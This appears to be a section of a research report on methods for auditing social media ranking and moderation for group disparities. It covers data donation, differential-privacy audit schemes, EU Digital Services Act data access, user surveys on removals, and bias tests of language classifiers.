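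*How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) compares 1,542 women with 1,058 men. For each news story, news source, hashtag and recommended group, The Markup calculated the percentage of each gender that had received it, usually over two weeks. The median gap was 3 percentage points across all of the project's comparisons, which also included those between Biden and Trump voters and between generations.

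Many gaps of that size would arise by chance. Panellists stayed for a median of 42 days, so perhaps 700 women and 480 men were active in a given fortnight. If a story reached 5% of both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 2.5 percentage points about one time in twenty. The Markup published the comparisons on a dashboard, *Split Screen* (2021), that listed the largest gaps first, so large gaps caused by chance would have tended to appear near the top.

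The program recorded only the first seven posts in each feed. It also didn't account for panellists' friends or the groups they had joined, which largely determine what Facebook has available to show. If women belong to more school groups and see more posts about schools, the ranking may not have contributed to the difference. The Markup warned readers not to treat the gaps as evidence that Facebook had targeted anyone.

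The panel's published data end in June 2022. Later researchers have used volunteers' feeds for experiments, which avoids the problem of friends and groups. Behzad and colleagues describe one by Wang, Huang and others (2024), which compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one using more than 800,000 tweets shown to 243 users over several weeks. The algorithmic feed contained fewer news items, but they were slightly more reliable. A similar study with enough women and men could test whether the algorithm changes women's feeds more than men's.

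### Donated viewing histories

In a data donation, users download their own records from the platform and give researchers a copy. European data protection law requires platforms to provide these files, as the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) explains in its *Guide to Investigating Social Media Algorithms*. Donation works for people who use only a phone, and the records cover activity from before the study, when donors had no reason to change their behaviour for researchers.

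Data donation can also reach people whom panels miss. GIJN describes how the reporter Malick Gai collected TikTok histories from five Senegalese migrants in the United States who relied on the app for information in their own language. They had watched many videos with false or misleading claims about immigration, including one that New York's mayor was handing out $50 million to migrants. Five histories can't show whether speakers of that language get worse information than English speakers do, but an auditor could count such videos in a larger comparison.

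Larger projects have mostly studied other questions and recruited whoever was easiest to reach. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos faster, paid 100 TikTok users $15 each for about six months of viewing history. Of the donors, 67% were women, 60% were aged 18 to 24 and none was over 44. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which examines how TikTok responds to its users, recruited participants through posters around a university campus and through the online survey service Prolific.

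A hundred donors are too few for most comparisons between groups. Among Tan and colleagues' sock puppets on YouTube, the share of political videos had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If real viewers varied as much, a study with 67 women and 32 men would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.4 points. The gap between the male-coded and female-coded accounts was only 3.8 points, which would take about 90 donors of each gender to detect. If the real gap between men and women were only 0.8 points, because their viewing habits overlap, it would take about 2,000 of each.

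*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (Shang and Li, 2025) covers 153,561 videos and the viewing behaviour and personal attributes of 10,000 volunteers. Shang and Li built the dataset for other researchers and used it to test recommendation algorithms, but an auditor could use such data to compare groups.

Income is harder to obtain than gender. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the price of a user's phone as a proxy, because platforms can obtain it but rarely know a user's income. Among its simulated users, age and phone price had the largest effects on how varied the recommendations were, though all the differences were small. Women's feeds were slightly more varied than men's. Real donors could easily report their phone model, but auditors would have to check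 how well its price tracks income in each country.

A donated history also leaves out the videos that TikTok could have shown but didn't. If Spanish-speaking donors saw less local news than English-speaking donors, the auditor couldn't tell whether TikTok ranked those videos low or had few to show. The same problem arises with Kyrgyz videos on YouTube.

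## Tests that use the platform's own records

TikTok still has the videos it could have shown a data donor but didn't. Platforms hold, or can reconstruct, the set of posts available for each feed, the score their ranking model gave each post for each viewer, and a log of every impression. They often also have the gender or date of birth users entered at sign-up. An auditor with these records could compare women's share of the posts shown with their share of the posts available at that moment, without guessing anyone's gender. But the records contain private data and trade secrets, and the company decides who may use them unless a law governs access.

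### How an outsider could question the ranking model

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, designed a test that would let an outsider query a platform's ranking model without seeing its code or anyone's data. Their worked example is a job ad, though the same steps would suit an ordinary post:

1. The auditor recruits women and men who are qualified for the job, then uploads the ad and a separate list of people for each gender.
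2. The platform runs its live model on everyone listed and gets a relevance score for each person, which is its prediction of how likely that person is to engage with the ad. It holds temporary factors, such as the time of day, constant.
3. The platform counts how many people on each list got each score, adds random noise to the counts and returns only the noisy counts.
4. The auditor compares the women's scores with the men's.

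This design avoids several problems of outside audits. Participants state their own gender, so the auditor doesn't need to infer it. Rival advertisers and differences in who is online can't affect the result, because nobody has to see the ad. The platform doesn't need to collect sensitive details, because the auditor supplies the groups. Volunteers may still differ from other users, so Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead draw a random sample from users who have already given the platform such details.

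The noise protects people's privacy, because relevance scores can reveal personal information. If a model rates an ad for disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may well be disabled or caring for someone who is. Totals can also reveal individual scores. An auditor who ran the test twice, leaving one woman out the second time, could work out her score by subtracting one total from the other.

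### Setting the noise

Differential privacy limits how much the results can depend on any one person. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two lists $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by one person and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives more protection. When $\epsilon$ is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with a particular woman on the list as without her, so the auditor learns almost nothing about her.

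One person can change each count by at most one, so the platform can meet the definition by adding to each count a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\epsilon$. This distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. At $\epsilon=0.1$, 95% of the random numbers fall between −30 and 30, so if 60 women got a certain score, the auditor might see 41 or 83. At $\epsilon=1$, the range is −3 to 3.

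Each further question about the same people uses up some of their protection. An auditor with a total allowance of 1 who wants to ask ten questions can use only 0.1 on each.

### What privacy costs in extra people

The auditor can make up for the noise by recruiting more people. Imana and colleagues proved how many are enough in each group:

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||Y|}{\delta}\ \text{ without noise,}\qquad n\ge\frac{8}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{3|A||Y|}{\delta}\ \text{ with noise}$$

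Here $\alpha$ is the largest gap between groups that the auditor will tolerate, $|A|$ is the number of groups, $|Y|$ is the number of possible scores and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. The second formula requires $\epsilon$ to be greater than $\alpha/2$. For two groups, 100 possible scores and 95% confidence, the formulas give:

| Tolerated gap | People per group without noise | People per group with noise |
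|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 450 | 1,879 |
| 10 points | 1,798 | 7,515 |
| 5 points | 7,190 | 30,057 |

The first row is Imana and colleagues' own example. They show that noise multiplies the requirement by at most 6.34, and typically by about 4.

Even a factor of 4 often overstates how much privacy noise increases the number of people needed. The proof reserves half of the permitted error for the noise, and halving the error left for sampling quadruples the number of people needed. That split is about right at $\epsilon=0.1$. At $\epsilon=1$ the noise needs much less than half, and a more efficient split would reduce the 1,879 people to about 650. Precision affects the number of people more than privacy does, since looking for a 5-point gap instead of a 20-point one takes 16 times as many people with or without noise.

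A tolerance of 20 points is also very generous. Imana and colleagues liken it to the four-fifths rule, under which American regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. But if 10% of men and 5% of women got a high score, the 5-point gap would be well within the tolerance, even though women's rate would be half of men's.

The basic version of the test has a worse flaw, because it compares the groups one score at a time. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100. Every man outranks every woman, yet the groups' shares at each score differ by only 2 percentage points (2% of one group and none of the other), so the model passes. For continuous scores, Imana and colleagues compare the share of each group above a given score. An auditor should do the same with whole-number scores, which in this example would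 show a gap of 100 percentage points. But adding up many noisy counts also adds up their noise, so the sample sizes in the table might no longer be enough.

The scheme compares viewers, but most disputes about visibility concern authors. An outside auditor could adapt it to run the name-swap test suggested for LinkedIn, by comparing one audience's scores for the same post under a woman's name and a man's. This would not show whether the post entered anyone's candidate pool, so a post could score fairly in the test and still be excluded on the platform before it is scored.

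### Seventy million rankings on LinkedIn

Imana and colleagues left the implementation of their scheme for future work, but outsiders have run privacy-protected tests on a platform's real records. *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, written mainly by researchers at the OpenMined Foundation, which develops privacy software, describes one such test at LinkedIn. Four auditors, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent their code to LinkedIn instead of receiving its data. LinkedIn ran the code on impression data from 70 million feed-ranking events across 18 industry categories and returned results protected by differential privacy. LinkedIn also set the privacy budget for each request.

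The auditors wrote and tested their code on mock data, which was smaller and tidier than the real records. The real ones had many extreme values, and some analyses that worked on the mock data had problems on the real data. The team had to make repeated requests to learn what the records looked like.

The auditors asked whether viewing activity differed across industries and how the choice of recommendation algorithm affected the job ads people saw. The published results answer only the first question, and only loosely. Technology, finance and law were over-represented at two to three times their shares of American employment, while manual work was under-represented.

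The paper's chart shows each industry's share of LinkedIn posts, so it describes who writes on a network for professionals. Office workers would be over-represented there under any ranking rule, so the chart does not support the paper's claim that the method can find "subtle algorithmic biases". To test the ranking, the auditors could have compared each industry's share of impressions with its share of posts. The paper reports no comparison by gender, age or ethnicity. Its main contribution is to show that a large platform can let outsiders analyse its production records without showing them any individual's data.

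### Company estimates of ethnicity

Platforms that want to compare ethnic groups usually have to estimate their users' ethnicity first. In 2021 Meta described a plan to combine estimates from surnames and postcodes with answers to a voluntary survey, splitting the answers among outside institutions so that none held a readable copy. In 2024 LinkedIn's engineers described a similar system for the United States. It combines such estimates with members' voluntary reports of their race, and uses encryption and differential privacy so that LinkedIn sees only group totals.

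It is less clear whether these programmes still run in 2026. LinkedIn said in November 2025 that it tests its feed for differences between groups, but this does not confirm that it still estimates ethnicity. Meta has had a legal reason to continue in advertising. Imana and colleagues note that its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department also required it to let an approved outside body verify its efforts to reduce skew. Court supervision was due to end in June 2026, so the work may now depend on whether Meta chooses to continue.

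### What European law requires

The European Union has done the most to make platforms examine their own systems. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. These risks include harm to the right to non-discrimination, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), so unequal visibility could qualify. But the law does not specify which groups to compare or which baseline to use.

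Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an independent audit every year. The platform hires and pays the auditor, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023). Auditors must reach "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that they haven't missed an error or omission.

In practice, these reports concentrate on harms other than unequal visibility. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominated the latest round. They also traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: official guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Unequal visibility was not among the main themes, though individual reports may discuss it.

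Article 40(12) lets outside researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, get data that is already public on the platform. "Vetted" researchers at research institutions can also apply for non-public data under Article 40(4). They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

The second route could in principle settle many disputes about visibility. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data researchers may request, including individual users' exposure histories, their networks, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests. LinkedIn is among the platforms covered. A vetted researcher could request data that the women who switched their gender setting lacked, such as impressions for a large random sample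 of men and women before and after an algorithm update. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request, but its commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal.

### How the first requests have fared

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since the end of October 2025. The national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on each application. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's regulator. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, but it can take longer if it gives reasons.

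One team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. As they recount in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator turned them down in February 2026 because they did not meet five of its seven conditions. Among other things, they had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers and had said too little about their independence from commercial interests. Two of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so less experienced applicants can't expect an easier time.

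Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly about illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had yet obtained any data. There were still no approvals in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller described platforms' data catalogues as "highly superficial", which forces applicants to guess what data exists. A study that compares several platforms also needs a separate application for each.

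The Commission has so far enforced the right to public data more firmly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. According to the decision, as described in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), X had no procedure for assessing applications for five months after the duty took effect, and granted none in that time. Three part-time employees later handled them, and in May 2024 X accepted 4.7%. The Commission also ruled that X can't use its terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public pages, which makes audits like those of Twitter's followers and trends legally safer. In October 2025 it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give adequate access to public data.

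### Who is left out

Journalists and campaigners without a post at a research institution can't apply for non-public data, although they have produced many of the best-known audits. Money is a barrier even for academics. According to notes on *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a commentary by researchers who took part in the pilot, grants require data access and getting access requires funding. This most affects early-career researchers and those at poorer institutions.

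Researchers outside the EU may apply, since the law limits the purpose of the research, not the applicant's location. But a study of how YouTube serves Kyrgyz speakers in Kyrgyzstan would not qualify by itself, because it concerns no risk in the EU. Marsh and Seiling report that, for public data, the Commission accepts wider comparisons if they help researchers understand a European risk. A study might therefore include users in Kyrgyzstan as a comparison group, but the law gives nobody a right to data for a study of those users alone.

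Other countries offer researchers less access. Researchers in Britain still face significant barriers, according to an expert taskforce's final report, described in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has stronger powers than researchers there do. In October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X lost a court challenge to Ofcom's demands for moderation data, including how many users had seen harmful content (*Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, The Straits Times, 2026). In the United States, a bill introduced in 2022 proposed giving access to researchers approved by the National Science Foundation.

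### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

Auditors have sometimes used the small part of a platform's records that it shares with customers. Meta, for example, tells advertisers how many men and women saw each ad. The campaign group Global Witness bought job ads on Facebook that did not target either gender, and found from these figures that some went overwhelmingly to men or to women.

The evidence led to findings against Meta in two countries. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had unlawfully distinguished between women and men when showing job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an official body that handles discrimination complaints, also found indirect discrimination by sex. Neither body can fine Meta or order it to change its software.

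An ad's audience alone doesn't show why the ad reached mostly men. Other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, for example, so academic auditors run a second ad for comparison. But without access to Meta's records, an academic audit can't reach a firm conclusion. In a complaint under EU equality law, that lack of access is partly Meta's problem, because once the facts suggest discrimination, the company has to show that there was none.

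### Whether to trust a test that the company runs

Imana and colleagues' scheme works only if the platform runs its real model on the auditor's list and reports the scores honestly. They think this is a strong but reasonable assumption when the audit is backed by law. A company that cheats risks heavy penalties, like those Volkswagen faced over its diesel emissions, and even accidental errors damage its reputation. They also note that financial accounts are useful despite occasional fraud.

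The Volkswagen case also supports the opposite view, because the cars' software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A platform could easily recognise an audit conducted through an interface built for auditors. Platforms can also provide bad data by mistake, as Facebook did when it accidentally gave academics faulty data and undermined the research they had based on it.

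Selective questioning is probably a bigger risk than outright cheating. A company can report every figure truthfully and still choose which groups, baseline and period to use and which results to publish. It can also change the system during a study. The commentary on the Digital Services Act cites Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election as an example of how undisclosed algorithm changes can bias the results.

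An auditor paid by a company may still find against it. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting, which Pornhub hired for its audit, has rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. But anyone can see whether a website checks visitors' ages, while outsiders can't see a skew in ranking. An auditor who didn't look for one would therefore face little criticism.

Who designs a test matters more than whose computers run it. In Imana and colleagues' scheme, the outside auditor picks the content, the people and the measure, which leaves the company much less room to steer the result. The auditor could also check the platform's answers by running the same job ad live to the same people. If the platform reported equal scores for men and women but the ad reached mostly men, the auditor would have grounds to demand the auction records.

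## What surveys, classifier tests and disclosures show about moderation

Auditors can read the posts that a system ranked, but they usually can't read posts that a platform has deleted, so they can't judge whether those posts broke the rules. Downranking is even harder to study because users often don't know it has happened to their posts. In 2022 BSR, a consultancy that Meta had hired to review its moderation, reported that Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it placed their posts lower in feeds. EU law now generally requires platforms to tell users about both. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) also argue in *(In)visible moderation* that bias in moderation is hard to assess because so much of the process is invisible.

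A fair comparison between groups also needs a number that almost nobody has, which is how often each group breaks the rules.

### Equal removal rates and unequal errors

A moderator or an automated filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is the removal of a post that follows the rules, and a false negative is a failure to remove a post that breaks them. For a group $g$, the error rates are

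$$\text{FPR}_g=\frac{\text{rule-abiding posts removed}}{\text{all rule-abiding posts}}\qquad \text{FNR}_g=\frac{\text{rule-breaking posts left up}}{\text{all rule-breaking posts}}$$

If a share $v_g$ of the group's posts break the rules, the share that the platform removes is

$$R_g=v_g(1-\text{FNR}_g)+(1-v_g)\,\text{FPR}_g$$

An auditor may be able to estimate $R_g$, but many combinations of the other three numbers produce the same result. Suppose that two groups publish 10,000 posts each:

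| | Group A | Group B | Group B, with group A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Posts that follow the rules | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Rule-abiding posts removed | 90 | 490 | 95 |
| All removals | 890 | 890 | 495 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5.2% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

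In the first two columns, the platform removes 890 posts from each group, but it is five times as likely to remove a rule-abiding post if someone in group B wrote it. More than half of group B's removals are mistakes, compared with a tenth of group A's. In the last column, the platform treats the groups alike but removes far fewer posts from group B than from group A. An auditor who looked only at removal rates would miss the unequal treatment in the first case and wrongly report it in the second.

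The same problem complicates American arguments about political bias. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* describes a *Nature* study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend pro-Trump users than pro-Biden users, but the pro-Trump users also shared far more misinformation. Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship*, a review of such studies, found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more because of their views. Critics can still dispute what the researchers counted as misinformation, as they can any count of rule-breaking posts.

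### Who reports losing posts

Outsiders can't see deleted posts, so some researchers ask users what they have lost. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed 909 American adults through a paid online panel, recruiting extra transgender people, conservatives and members of racial minorities. They asked whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down respondents' content or accounts "for reasons you disagreed with". Overall, 29% reported losing content and 12% reported losing an account.

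Among transgender people, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender people (those whose gender matches the one assigned at birth). The figures for conservatives and political moderates were 34% and 25%. For accounts, the clearest difference by race was between Black users, 16% of whom had lost one, and white users, at 10%. The team then estimated odds ratios that adjust for gender, race, sexual orientation, education, income, age and politics:

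| Comparison | Lost content (95% interval) | Lost an account (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender against other users | 3.22 (2.06–5.07) | 4.01 (2.14–7.55) |
| Conservatives against moderates | 1.77 (1.04–3.01) | 2.94 (1.48–5.94) |
| Black against white users | 1.43 (0.99–2.06) | 2.51 (1.51–4.17) |
| Women against men | 1.21 (0.87–1.69) | 1.12 (0.71–1.79) |
| Each step up a seven-step income scale | 1.06 (0.97–1.15) | 1.02 (0.90–1.16) |

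The survey gives no sign that women lose more than men, or poorer people more than richer ones, but it can't rule out moderate differences. For example, at the upper end of the interval for content, the odds of losing content would be 2.3 times as high for people at the top of the income scale as for those at the bottom.

Haimson and colleagues did not adjust for how much people post, and someone who posts more has more posts that could be removed. If every post had the same small risk of removal, transgender users would need to post only about twice as much as cisgender users to produce the gap between 46% and 26%.

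A second survey asked what the removed posts had contained. The team analysed answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or an account. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 had lost posts that the researchers judged clearly false, compared with 2 of the 66 transgender participants. Fourteen transgender participants and 2 conservatives had lost posts that were removed as "adult" but seemed to follow the site's guidelines. One person had shared a link to an educational blog about gender-affirming surgery on Facebook, whose rules allow nudity in that context. Another reported that a site had flagged videos of their cats as sexual. Among the 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

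Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black users more often lost posts that followed them or fell into a grey area. In the terms used above, conservatives would have a higher rate of rule-breaking and the other two groups a higher false positive rate. This is plausible, but the researchers did not see the posts and classified them from users' descriptions. They also note that they are all politically liberal, which may have affected their judgement of what was false or offensive.

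The question is also worded so that someone who accepts that a deleted post broke the rules should answer "no", which means the survey counts disputed removals, not all removals or all mistakes. In 22.5% of cases, participants believed that another user acting as a moderator had taken the content down, so some of the removals were not the company's decision. Surveys also can't count downranking that users never noticed.

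### Tamil, Quechua, Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili

The most extensive newer survey covers speakers of languages that moderation software handles poorly. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) conducted it for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, and reported it in *Content Moderation in the Global South*. They surveyed 562 frequent social media users between April 2024 and March 2025, and also interviewed users, moderators, campaigners and company staff.

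| Language | Countries | Reported removals or restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 57.8% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 22.4% |

Judging from the percentages, each language group had 111 to 161 people, which would give margins of error of 7 to 9 points in a random sample. The gap between Tamil and Kiswahili speakers is too large to be due to chance, but language may not be the cause. Tamil speakers often suspected political censorship, and many Maghrebi Arabic speakers were posting about the war in Gaza. The survey had no comparison group of English or Spanish speakers, so it can't show that speakers of these four languages lose more posts than other people.

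A removal reported by a Quechua speaker may not involve a post in Quechua, because many Quechua speakers also post in Spanish. Some told the interviewers that they switched to Quechua when they expected a platform to remove a post in Spanish, since posts in Quechua often went unmoderated. The same lack of moderation means that harassment in Quechua stays up.

The interviews are more informative about how errors arise. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each. Companies often assumed that anyone who spoke a language could moderate all of its varieties, so a Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most of the posts from Tanzania. A representative of one company said it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Some moderators of Tamil posts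 saw only a machine translation into English and did not know what the original language was.

Company representatives defended using a single set of rules worldwide, saying it treats people equally wherever they live and makes it easier to resist governments that want to silence critics. They also said that good automated tools are difficult and expensive to build for languages with so little text to train them on.

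TikTok, by contrast, adapted some rules to each region. Its moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country, but leave it up if it came from Tunisia. This rule makes women in one region less visible than women in another even if moderators apply it perfectly. An audit that measured errors against TikTok's own rules would not detect this difference.

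### Tests of the software

Platforms do much of their moderation with classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "hate speech" or "acceptable". An auditor who can run a classifier can test it without recovering deleted posts. One test is to give it posts that speakers of the language have already judged and calculate, for each group, how often it flags acceptable posts and how often it misses hate speech. Another is to change only the identity mentioned in a sentence and see whether the result changes.

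Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language*, used the second approach in Bengali, which has more than 260 million speakers but relatively little data for training software. They trained two language models separately on each of 19 public datasets, producing 38 classifiers that scored how positive or negative a text was. They then compared the scores for texts similar in content and structure but signalling different identities, for example through names, words for relatives or regional vocabulary.

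Of the 38 classifiers, 61% gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24% to female ones. For religion, 61% favoured Muslim identities and 24% Hindu ones, and for nationality, 50% favoured Bangladeshis and 26% Indians. Only about six classifiers showed no significant gender difference. If none were biased by gender, about 36 would be expected to show no significant difference at the usual 5% level.

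Das and colleagues found no significant link between the biases and the backgrounds of the dataset developers, most of whom were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. The choice of model mattered more, as classifiers based on BanglaBERT, a model made for Bengali, were generally less biased than those based on the multilingual mBERT. No dataset was free of bias, and some that did well on one trait did badly on another, so a platform can't assume that a classifier that passes a test for gender bias will also pass one for religious bias.

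These classifiers measure sentiment, though, and none determines whether a post stays up. A moderation filter with the same bias might flag posts more often when they mention women, depending on how heavily it relied on negative language and where the company set its threshold. The counts also don't show whether the score differences were large enough to change any decision.

Dialect causes similar problems. Haimson and colleagues cite research in which software associated "imma", an African American English form of "I'm going to", with hate speech and threats. Elswah and colleagues found that language models handle Maghrebi dialects less well than more widely used forms of Arabic. Training data for Tamil often come from government documents or classical literature, but people online mix Tamil with English and write it in Latin letters. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha,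 2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts working on harmful content in the same four languages, also describes moderation systems as struggling with those languages.

Platforms have been replacing such classifiers with large language models. One argument for them is that they may be more consistent than human moderators. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, accepts that they may do better than current systems but expects their errors to affect some groups more than others. Most of the text they learn from is in English, and much of the rest is machine-translated or comes from narrow sources such as religious texts and Wikipedia. Developers also have to trade off performance between languages, and they have a commercial reason to favour the languages of richer markets.

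Wisniak's report gives reasons to expect a disparity but no measured error rates for each group. Elswah and colleagues report that companies already use language models to moderate Quechua, which surprised several specialists who thought the technology wasn't ready. Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so those doubts may be out of date for some languages. An auditor would have to test the current models.

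An auditor would need only about 260 rule-abiding posts in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the example above, where the false positive rates were 1% and 5.2%. Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% would take about 2,300 posts in each dialect. Finding people who know each dialect well enough to judge the posts is harder, and labels from people who misread it would build the same errors into the test. The result would apply only to the model and instructions tested, as with the laboratory tests of ranking. A platform may also use a different threshold for removal, and human reviewers who correct some of the mistakes.

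### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

During violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an independent review of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. For this review, BSR examined Meta's internal data and individual cases and interviewed staff and affected users.

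BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew before anyone reported them. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A classifier usually increases both correct and mistaken removals, so this difference would tend to raise the false positive rate in Arabic and the false negative rate in Hebrew. BSR did find that Meta missed more violations in Hebrew, though missed violations are harder to measure than mistaken removals. It also found errors in the other direction, including wrongful removals of Israelis' posts and Arabic incitement against Israelis that stayed up.

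BSR suggested further causes for the errors in Arabic. The classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't speak it. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which drew partly on US terrorist lists, also affected Palestinians more, because Hamas governed Gaza and the policy made no exception for praising what it did as a government. In one case, a contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a block list after finding the name of an armed group on a US Treasury list. This hid the hashtag from search results, although many people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

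Wrongful removals also reduced the reach of later posts. Each one could add a "strike" to the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or lower its posts in feeds. Meta cancelled the strike only if the user appealed successfully, so users who didn't know how to appeal lost more visibility for the same moderation mistake.

BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, but it found several cases of unintentional bias, in which policies that looked neutral affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It published no error rates, saying the data weren't good enough for formal disclosure. It also had no figures on how often people in Israel and Palestine broke the rules in Arabic or Hebrew. Comparing errors per user adjusts for the number of speakers of each language, but not for how much they post. The review is therefore good evidence of the direction of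 the disparity and of several causes, but not of its size.

Meta's first response, *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, stressed the good practice BSR had found, such as a special operations centre staffed by Arabic and Hebrew speakers. Three years later, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Four of the 16 were things it was already doing by September 2022 and had previously listed under "no further action". Since November 2024, Meta has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. It expects this to reduce errors, but its update includes no error rates from before or after the change. Meta decided not to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, citing limited resources. It also said it did not necessarily accept any of BSR's findings.

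BSR also reported that Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers when the number of cases rose as much as tenfold. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. These counts can show that a language has no moderators, but otherwise they need to be compared with the workload. Ten moderators who receive 1,000 reports a day have five times as long for each report as 100 moderators who receive 50,000. Platforms also don't have to publish counts for Arabic, Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua, or say which dialects their moderators understand. Article 42 also requires indicators of how accurate automated moderation is in each official language. These could be more useful than headcounts if platforms specify whether they mean the share of removals that were wrong or the share of rule-abiding posts that were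 removed. For group B in the example, the first is 55% and the second is 5.2%.

### TikTok's rules against showing poverty

Moderation rules, as well as errors, can make some people less visible. In 2020 The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* published internal guidelines for TikTok's "For You" feed, where most videos get their viewers. TikTok told moderators to keep videos that showed slums, rural fields or dilapidated housing out of new users' recommendations, though beautiful rural scenery could be exempt. In videos filmed in ordinary homes, moderators had to look for details such as a crack in the wall or "old and disreputable decorations". The guidelines also covered physical traits, including wrinkles, beer bellies and dwarfism.

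TikTok didn't need to know anyone's income to apply these rules, because housing served as a proxy. The stated reason was that such videos might make new users less likely to stay. A TikTok spokesman told The Intercept that the rules were an early and blunt attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use when its reporters obtained them. The Intercept replied that the document never mentioned bullying, and its sources said the rules had been in use until at least late 2019.

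The guidelines are unusually direct evidence of intent, but they don't show how many videos moderators held back, how much reach poorer users lost, or what TikTok does in 2026. The Intercept couldn't establish how widely TikTok had applied them. An outside auditor could look for a similar rule by filming comparable clips in front of a well-kept wall and a cracked one and posting them from matched accounts. If reach varied as much as in the LinkedIn example, about 47 clips of each kind would be enough to detect a halving of reach. But viewers might also prefer the well-kept room, and only the platform's records could separate their reaction from a moderator's decision.

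### What X tells users about limits on their posts

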